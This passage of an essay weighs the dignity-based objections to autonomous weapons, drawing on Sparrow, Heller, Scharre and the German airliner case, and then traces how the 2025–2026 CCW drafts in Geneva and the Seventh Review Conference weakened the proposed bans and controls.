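Rosert and Sauer have a broader idea of dignity and object that an autonomous weapon reduces its victim to "a data point in an automated killing machinery". They also give campaigners a strategic reason to put dignity first, since better technology may undermine the claim that machines cannot tell soldiers from civilians. This is sensible advice about which argument would last longest, but it doesn't show that the dignity argument is sound.

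Heller's examples show that reducing people to data is common in modern war. A radar that locates an enemy gun from the path of its shells gives the crew firing back no information about the men beside the gun. Rosert and Sauer could reply that the crew knows the data represents people, but the officer who activates an autonomous weapon knows this too.

Germany told the 2014 meeting of experts in Geneva that even in war "human beings cannot be made simple objects of machine action." The wording recalls German constitutional law, which gives dignity more definite content. In 2006 the Federal Constitutional Court struck down a law allowing the air force to shoot down hijacked airliners. The judges held that the state would be treating the innocent passengers as mere objects in an operation to save others. But they saw no such violation where only the hijackers were on board, because the state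 would be holding them responsible for what they had chosen to do.

By that reasoning, an army does not treat a saboteur as an object when it shoots him for bringing explosives to its depot, but it treats the lost driver as less than a person if it knowingly accepts his death to save money on a sensor. The court was considering a human order to fire, so it did not decide whether a machine may carry out such an order. Its judgment suggests, however, that the reason for an attack matters more to dignity than the mechanism.

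Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who wrote *Army of None* (2018), objects that war has no tradition of giving enemies a dignified death. Soldiers burn, drown and bleed to death, and the law permits much of this. The Strategy Bridge's *Respect for Persons and the Ethics of Autonomous Weapons* bases its answer on Kant's principle that nobody should treat a person merely as a means. If treating a person that way is wrong, the essay argues, it also seems wrong to let a mere means, such as an autonomous weapon, decide how to treat a person.

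Scharre is right about combat, although the laws of war do protect dignity elsewhere. The Geneva Conventions forbid "outrages upon personal dignity" against prisoners, the wounded and others who are out of the fight. The Kantian answer is less convincing than it sounds. To treat someone merely as a means is to use him for one's own ends, as when a commander ties a prisoner to the front of a tank. Attacking someone with an instrument doesn't use him in that way. The Kantian answer also assumes that the instrument makes the decision.

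### Whether a wrong can rest on social meaning

Sparrow's argument that using autonomous weapons expresses disrespect for the people they target avoids most of these problems. It doesn't require the machine to decide anything, or soldiers to reflect before they shoot. It also passes the equal-performance test, since using such a weapon could be disrespectful even if it were as accurate as a soldier. But the argument rests on what people currently think, which is an odd basis for calling something wrong in itself.

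The Greek historian Herodotus writes that King Darius of Persia asked some Greeks, who burned their dead, what it would take to make them eat their fathers' bodies. They answered that nothing would. He then asked some Indians, who ate their dead, what it would take to make them burn the bodies, and they begged him not to speak of it. Both peoples accepted a duty to honour the dead but disagreed about how to do it. A Greek who ate his father would have wronged him, even though the same act was a duty among the Indians.

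In the same way, a duty to respect one's enemy could be universal even if custom determined what respect involves. Killing by machine would then be wrong only where people understood it as an insult. This objection would still be intrinsic by definition, because the wrong would not depend on error rates or consequences, but it would not fit the traditional idea of a *malum in se*, an act such as murder that is wrong whatever a society thinks of it. Sparrow admits that trying to create such a category by convention is "intellectually unsettling", though he thinks people have always argued about what belongs in it.

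The evidence for a custom of regarding autonomous weapons as disrespectful is weak. Sparrow relied on Carpenter's 2013 survey of Americans, and thought the most plausible explanation for their opposition was that they found such weapons disrespectful. Later surveys suggest that fewer than half of respondents have a moral objection, and that most drop their preference for a human pilot if the machine would kill fewer civilians. The objection therefore seems weaker than the one to mutilating corpses, which people wouldn't usually give up for a modest improvement in accuracy.

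Not every custom deserves weight. If the soldiers of one army believed that it was degrading to be killed by a woman, their enemies would have no duty to keep women out of combat, because the belief is itself an insult to women. If the same soldiers held the harmless belief that a body must be buried facing east, their enemies should bury it that way when they could, though they would not have to send a burial party under fire to do it. The revulsion at killer robots might resemble either belief. Finding out which requires asking whether there is good reason for the revulsion, and that leads back to the arguments about decisions and understanding that Sparrow had hoped to avoid.

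A wrong of this kind could also disappear. Sparrow recognises in a footnote that if a ban fails and robots become familiar, as artillery and submarines did, the revulsion may fade and his argument "will eventually lapse". He suspects that outrage is more likely to grow if states adopt a ban, because people will want to preserve the difference between "us" and "them". Yet he also says that if the campaign succeeds, people will see it as having recognised truths that already existed. Those truths could predate the treaty but would still depend on what the public felt.

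The custom may already have changed in some armies. A Russian or Ukrainian soldier who has spent two years under piloted drones may feel no more insulted by one that finds him without a pilot. No survey settles this, and soldiers at the front might feel more insulted. But if neither side understood the weapon as an insult, Sparrow's expressive argument would give no reason against using it there, while Heyns's objection would be unaffected. This dependence on custom is a considerable weakness in an argument for a worldwide ban, although the argument could still support a treaty among states whose citizens share the revulsion.

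### Systematic killing and whole operations

Schwarz and Renic find the wrong in how the killing is organised as a whole. Their 2023 article "Crimes of Dispassion" challenged the idea that killing becomes more humane when it is calm and methodical. Drawing on the history of systematic killing, they argued that killing organised this way encourages people to devalue those they target and wears down the moral agency of those who kill.

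Their reply to Heller gives a recent example from Project Maven, an American military system that uses AI to find possible targets in large amounts of data. It cites a report that a person working with the system can approve as many as 80 targets an hour, in what the report called a "rapid staccato" of acceptances. That leaves 45 seconds for each target. A human being approves every target, as Heyns asked, but it is doubtful that anyone does justice to the gravity of 80 such decisions in an hour.

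This example makes it hard to argue that autonomy is what makes the killing wrong. Maven with a person approving each target is not an autonomous weapon, yet using it seems to show less respect for the people targeted than using the depot gun does. The officer at the depot may have spent a week deciding what the gun should fire at and how it should recognise surrender. Schwarz and Renic could accept this, because they object to mechanised killing in general. But their argument would then also support limits on the pace and volume of killing by human operators, and it would give less reason to single out a slow gun guarding a short fence.

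Heller (2025), in *The Fetishization of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, asks why war would become more violent if the weapons had no concept of the value of life. He calls his position "unabashedly consequentialist" and says he would join the campaign against the weapons if they turned out to obey the law less well than soldiers. His question is a fair reply to critics' prediction that war will become more brutal, since that prediction needs evidence. It does not answer their other claim, that killing has a moral meaning only for humans and so should be left to them, because that claim does not depend on a prediction of more deaths.

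Comparing autonomous targeting to the worst systematic killings in history also needs care, because those killings were wrong above all in that the victims were prisoners or civilians whom nobody had any right to kill. Calm procedures made those murders easier to commit, which is a good reason to distrust such procedures, but using them to kill lawful targets is not the same crime.

Sparrow's *Robots and Respect Revisited* moves from autonomous weapon systems to autonomous military operations, and this change of scale bears directly on his 2016 concession. At the depot, an officer can supply the relation to the dead man because she chose the fence, the hours and the target profile. But suppose software planned an offensive, picked the areas to attack, wrote the target profiles and sent out the drones, while a general approved the plan as a whole. The general would have intended to win the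 battle, but he might never have considered why men carrying launchers on that riverbank should die. It becomes less plausible to call the weapon a person's tool as people choose less of what it does.

Nagel's constraint therefore counts more strongly against such an operation than against the gun. It would also apply to a human staff that produced plans nobody read. Respect seems to require that some person adopt the reason for attacking people of this kind, in this place, and be able to state it.

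### Dignity against lives

Even if machine killing is intrinsically wrong, that wrong still has to be weighed against others. At the depot this is easy, because the gun and the sentry each shoot two harmless people a year, so an army that chose the sentry would cause no additional bystander deaths. But if engineers improved the gun until it shot only one, keeping the sentry for the sake of dignity would mean one more dead farmer or lost driver each year.

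Some critics would still have a human make the decision to kill. Daniele Amoroso and his co-authors hold that no improvement in performance could override the demands of dignity. Robin Geiss, a German international lawyer, has suggested that even the irrationality in a human decision to kill may be part of what gives it moral substance, though that would be difficult to explain to the family of someone killed by an irrational decision.

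Jenkins and Purves think that respect for people is a reason to use autonomous weapons. If it would be permissible to send soldiers, and autonomous weapons could be expected to kill fewer civilians than soldiers would, then sending the weapons is consistent with an ordinary understanding of respect. The people whose lives the weapons would save also have dignity, so it would be one-sided to consider only how people are killed.

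Sparrow argues that civilians have a right not to be attacked at all, so an army can't defend attacking them by saying that others would have killed more. He also discounts evidence that villagers under attack might prefer machines. In his view, an army that offers people a choice between its robots and its frightened nineteen-year-old soldiers is threatening them either way, so any consent they give is coerced.

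He is right that such a choice cannot justify the army's presence, but the villagers' preference is still good evidence of how to treat them once the fighting has begun. A hostage who asks the robbers to put down the shotgun and keep only the pistol has not consented to the robbery, but refusing the request would not respect the hostage's dignity.

Unlike the villagers, the saboteur gets no extra protection from a more accurate gun, so if anyone has a complaint based on dignity alone, he does. Under Nagel's constraint, the army owes him an attack that responds to what he is doing and stops if he gives up. The depot gun meets both requirements, on terms an officer chose and can explain. He might still want a human being to have looked at him first, and many people would sympathise, but the sentry would have seen a shape at 150 metres in the dark, for about as long as it takes to aim.

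## What states have proposed to prohibit in Geneva

The ICRC wants a treaty that bans the use of autonomous weapons to target people. Under it, a human sentry would have to decide whether to fire on the man at the fence, however well the gun performed. The main forum for such a treaty is the CCW, whose 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal. A Group of Governmental Experts has discussed autonomous weapons there since 2017, and the group's drafts are the best record of which reasons for a ban governments have been willing to put into a legal text.

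### The ICRC's two bans

In May 2021 the ICRC recommended that states ban two kinds of autonomous weapon and restrict the rest. One ban would cover weapons whose effects their users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain, mainly because such weapons would strike indiscriminately. Better testing would weaken that reason. The other ban would cover weapons designed or used to apply force against people. The ICRC defended this ban on ethical grounds and as a way to protect civilians and soldiers who are out of the fight.

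By August 2026 the experts' draft contained a version of the first ban but not the second. In its working paper that month, the ICRC said this omission significantly undermined the draft and proposed adding its clause against targeting people. The clause shares the words "presence, proximity or contact" with the Ottawa Convention's definition of a mine but would reach further, banning the depot gun and a Claymore wired to a camera. It would also apply to a drone built to hunt tanks if soldiers set it to hunt people on foot. It would permit CAPTOR, whose target profile represented a submarine rather than people.

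The ICRC also wanted to restrict autonomous weapons to targets that are military "by nature", such as tanks, warships and military radars. A tank is unlikely to become civilian before the weapon strikes, whereas a bus carrying soldiers could do so once they get off. This reason is contingent too, since it would weaken if the weapon could tell that the soldiers had left the bus.

On 3 December 2026 the ICRC's blog urged states to revisit the ban on targeting people, starting from the principle that machines should not decide who lives or dies. Taken literally, that is an intrinsic objection, whereas the August paper had relied mainly on forecasts. Offering both kinds of reason makes political sense, because a government unpersuaded by one may accept the other. But they lead to different treaties, since states could reasonably exempt a well-tested gun behind a fence if the ban is based on forecasts,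 but not if it is based on the principle.

### What campaigners want

Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition of campaign groups, also wants two bans, one on autonomous weapons that target people and one on those that people cannot meaningfully control. It objects to reducing people to data, which it calls "digital dehumanisation". This is a form of the dignity argument, so part of its case is intrinsic. The second ban could also rest on an intrinsic reason, that a human ought to be in charge of killing, or on the practical reason that human control prevents harm.

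Other campaigners give more practical reasons. Article 36's *UK stays mute as France, Germany and 40 more states agree* calls a ban on anti-personnel autonomous weapons critical for protecting civilians. That reason would no longer apply if the weapons endangered civilians no more than human soldiers do. The group also thought states were unlikely to add the ban to the draft soon.

Campaigners nevertheless pressed governments to start negotiating on that draft. By August 2026, more than 70 states, including 66 parties to the CCW, had said they were ready to do so, according to Stop Killer Robots (2026). The campaigners were probably right to accept an incomplete text as a starting point, but what those states had endorsed therefore did not include the proposal with the most plausible intrinsic reason behind it.

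### Sex, age, ethnicity and nuclear launch

A narrower ban could forbid target profiles based on a person's sex, age or ethnicity. The experts' draft of December 2025 contained no such ban, but it did contain a request that states reduce "unintended bias", including bias in data sets. That request would cover software that mistook farmers of one ethnic group for fighters because its developers had trained it on too few pictures of those farmers. This concern is about accuracy, so it would no longer apply if the software could identify the farmers reliably.

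The clause on unintended bias would not cover an officer who deliberately set a drone to attack every man between 16 and 50. But the law already forbids that, just as it forbids ordering infantry to do the same, because neither sex nor age makes someone a combatant.

In a harder case, an officer tells a drone to attack men in enemy uniform carrying rifles, but to spare women dressed and armed the same way. All the drone's targets are lawful, but one could still object that the officer has made a person's sex a reason for killing him. That objection is intrinsic because it doesn't depend on any mistake, but it would apply equally to a human sniper following the same order.

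Nuclear launch falls outside the talks because the CCW deals with conventional weapons, so governments have taken it up at the UN General Assembly. A committee report from the Assembly's eightieth session lists a draft resolution on the "possible risks" of integrating AI into nuclear command, control and communications. Risk is a contingent reason, but an unusually strong one here, because one mistake could kill millions and nobody could collect enough real launch decisions to show that a machine made them as well as a person.

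### The draft of December 2025

The experts' group had worked since 2024 from a draft that its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, kept revising. The version of 18 December 2025, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), records what the group had provisionally agreed. Its most absolute clause forbids states, "in all circumstances", to use lethal autonomous weapon systems that:

- are of a nature to cause superfluous injury or unnecessary suffering
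- are inherently indiscriminate
- are for any other reason incapable of lawful use.

The first two items repeat tests that already apply to every weapon. The third is circular because it bans using a weapon if every use would already break the law. So the clause adds no new category of weapon that is unlawful in itself, and a lawyer reviewing the depot gun would ask the same questions without it.

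The clause may even be narrower than the ICRC's view of existing law, which is based on a weapon's normal or expected uses. The word "incapable" suggests the more permissive reading, under which one lawful use is enough for a weapon to avoid prohibition.

A second clause forbids states to use autonomous weapons whose effects they cannot anticipate and limit "as required by IHL in the circumstances of their use". The ICRC's proposed ban on unpredictable weapons became this clause. It applies to particular uses, so an army might break it by using a drone in a town but not by using the same drone in a desert. The ICRC supported the clause, but described it as implementing the existing ban on indiscriminate weapons and attacks.

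Under another clause, states were to refrain from manufacturing, stockpiling or transferring autonomous weapons that could not be used lawfully, except for a few for training and developing countermeasures. Like the bans on chemical weapons and anti-personnel mines, the clause covered more than use, but it applied only to weapons that failed the existing tests.

The draft also called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control" to ensure that the weapons complied with international law. Control is therefore a means of compliance, and this reason for it would no longer apply if a machine could follow the law equally well without it. Someone who thinks a person must decide on each killing would want control for its own sake, but the draft did not take that position. It expressly counted a weapon as autonomous even if a human operator had set the parameters of its targets, but it did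 not ban such weapons.

The suggested measures for keeping control affect the targeting functions differently. The table sets them beside the ICRC's proposals.

| Targeting function | Proposed limit | Reason given | Is the reason intrinsic? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | None | None | – |
| Identify and engage | No weapon that people trigger, or whose target profile represents people (ICRC) | Risk of unlawful attacks, police use and proliferation; machines should not decide who dies | The risks are not; the principle is |
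| Select | Only targets that are military by nature (ICRC) | Less chance that the target has become civilian | No |
| Select | Limits on target types, area, duration and number of attacks (December draft) | Users can anticipate and control the effects | No |
| Judge civilian harm | A human assesses the legal obligations (December draft) | Compliance with the law, with "due regard for ethical considerations" | Mostly not |
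| Stop | Users can deactivate the weapon in time, or it disables itself (December draft) | Compliance with the law | No |

The depot gun would satisfy most of the draft's measures, because the officer has limited its location, hours and targets and can switch it off. It might have been excluded by one measure, a recommendation that states keep autonomous weapons within a defined perimeter and "restrict their use to military objects". A saboteur is a person, not an object, so read literally, the measure would rule out using the gun against him. But its stated purpose was to reduce harm to civilians, and it was worded as something states "should" do, not as a prohibition.

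The only explicit references to ethics were the Martens Clause and the phrase "due regard for ethical considerations". Neither specified which considerations mattered, so one government could have cited the dignity of the enemy and another the lives of its own soldiers.

### What the group removed

The group met twice more in 2026. In March the American delegation rejected the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead (Varella 2026, *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2*, Women's International League for Peace and Freedom). Some delegations objected that existing law does not mention human control. Pakistan replied that states should ask whether a safeguard meets today's challenges, not whether its wording is already in the law. Pakistan had the better argument, since a group that could use only existing legal terms could hardly write a new rule.

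The American phrase would also have shifted the requirement from the weapon to the user's state of mind. An officer who honestly believed the weapon would work as intended, and had taken some care, might have met the standard even if she had no way to stop the weapon.

The American government had recently been in a dispute with Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, over the company's refusal to let the model run fully autonomous weapons. Varella quotes its chief executive, Dario Amodei, who gave another contingent objection, that such systems are "simply not reliable enough".

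On the fourth day of the final session, which began on 31 August, In den Bosch removed the clause on manufacturing and transfer. According to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), he explained that some delegations rejected "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, while "should" might weaken duties states already had. Austria and Brazil regretted the removal. Switzerland said the remaining text was already the minimum needed to move forward and urged delegations not to dilute it further.

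They diluted it further the next day. American and Russian diplomats spent nearly 15 hours revising the text, according to IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026), an Indian news agency's summary of findings by the *Washington Post* and Human Rights Watch. Compared with the earlier drafts, the adopted report had lost:

- the requirement that the weapons operate in a "predictable" and "reliable" way
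- the references to explainability and traceability, which would help investigators learn how a system chose a target and who was responsible
- the requirement that humans review targets identified by AI before an attack
- the reference to ethical considerations
- the references to designing and developing the weapons
- the references to international law in general, which became references to IHL alone
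- the duty not to manufacture or transfer weapons incapable of lawful use
- the restriction to military objects, which had already gone from the draft that the ICRC reviewed in August.

Most of these losses weakened protections against error, but two matter more to someone with an intrinsic objection. The reference to ethics had at least allowed a state to raise dignity when deciding how to use a weapon. Explainability would have helped a dead man's family learn why the gun had fired at him. Sparrow thinks they are owed that explanation however rarely the gun errs.

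The report still requires control and human judgement to comply with the law. Italy said people may exercise that control "directly or indirectly", which seems to include an officer who sets up a gun and then stops supervising it. According to a United Nations transcript of 4 September, Turkey stated for the record that the wording created no new legal standard and did not require constant human control. The chair did not dispute this before suspending the meeting.

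In den Bosch also discussed the definition in the same transcript. He distinguished a "specific group of targets", such as an enemy formation that the attackers have identified themselves, from a category within which the weapon chooses its own targets. On his account, a weapon that chooses within a category counts as autonomous. If an officer saw four men with anti-tank launchers and sent a drone to attack those four, the drone might fall outside the definition, but one sent to attack anyone carrying a launcher would fall within it.

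This distinction is close to the ICRC's argument from intent, which also depends on whether a person picked out the particular target. But the group used the distinction only to decide which weapons the rules should cover. It did not conclude that attacking someone as a member of a category is wrong.

Human Rights Watch wrote in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) that the report did not reflect all the group's progress but was still a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty.

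### The positions before the Review Conference

Four days after the group adopted its report, governments discussed what to do with it at a preparatory meeting. United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript of that meeting, shows how far apart they were:

- Austria wanted a mandate to negotiate a protocol that would "draw the line between the acceptable and the unacceptable". South Africa, Switzerland and Panama also wanted negotiations, and Panama regretted the removal of the ethical considerations.
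- France could accept a mandate to negotiate but was willing to settle for one that everybody could support. Britain asked for a new mandate without saying that it should lead to a treaty.
- India wanted more time for discussion and warned against stigmatising new technology.
- The United States wanted the group to clarify how existing law applied, and states to exchange information about their practice voluntarily.
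- Russia saw no convincing argument for new restrictions or prohibitions. It thought autonomous weapons had large advantages that could reduce harm, and that each state should decide how to control its own.

Russia most clearly rejected the idea that autonomous weapons are wrong in themselves, because it treated the whole question as one of results. The American position is compatible with several moral views, since a government could think machine killing is wrong and still doubt that a treaty would help. Self-interest may explain both positions better than philosophy, as both countries are major military powers that might want to use the weapons.

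Supporters of a treaty also did not generally rely on the objection that autonomous targeting is wrong in itself. According to the legal news service Jurist, most governments at the November conference maintained that the existing laws of war were not designed for automated targeting decisions. That is a reason to write new rules, but it does not establish that a machine wrongs the people it targets. The heads of the UN and the ICRC made a stronger appeal in August, warning that the world was "dangerously close" to crossing their moral red line, as quoted in The Irish Times' *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons* (2026).

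### How "negotiate" became "elaborate"

The Seventh Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026, and Russia blocked its agenda on the first day. The main proposal was to negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the campaign for the protocol, and Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one.

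*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that by Thursday evening, delegations had put all the operative parts of the proposal in square brackets, which mark disputed text. Some wanted the wording "consider and formulate" rather than "negotiate". Another sentence suggested that the new agreement would mainly "clarify" or "codify" existing law and develop new rules only "where necessary". If states had adopted that sentence, supporters of a ban on targeting people would first have had to persuade everyone that existing law was inadequate.

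On Friday afternoon, a draft for a "framework protocol" appeared. Few delegates seemed to understand the term, since the CCW is already a framework to which states attach protocols. The majority then gradually gave up the commitment to a protocol. By about two on Saturday morning, the proposal was to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions", which no longer specified whether the instrument would be binding.

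Russia reportedly objected to both "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". The second objection is surprising because the CCW's full name is the Convention on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Certain Conventional Weapons. The conference dropped the disputed words and agreed that the experts' group should "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". The group will meet in 2027 and 2028, and states will then decide whether the result is a binding protocol or something weaker.

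The outcome is slightly better for supporters of a treaty than it sounds. In 2021 states told the group to "elaborate, by consensus, possible measures" (United Nations, 2022), and in 2023 they asked it to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument" (United Nations, 2025). The group may now draft the instrument itself. Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who presided over the conference, could therefore defend the result as a "significant step forward". The ICRC (2026) regretted that states had not agreed on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate a binding instrument.

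The mandate does not exclude a ban on targeting people, but Russia or the United States could veto one at the drafting stage and again when states decide on the legal form. Løvold concludes that governments serious about binding rules will have to pursue them elsewhere, as opponents of landmines did in 1996. South Africa had warned in September that separate forums would deepen the divisions between states. Outside the CCW, supporters could adopt the ICRC's clause without Russian or American consent, but the clause would bind neither country unless that country joined.
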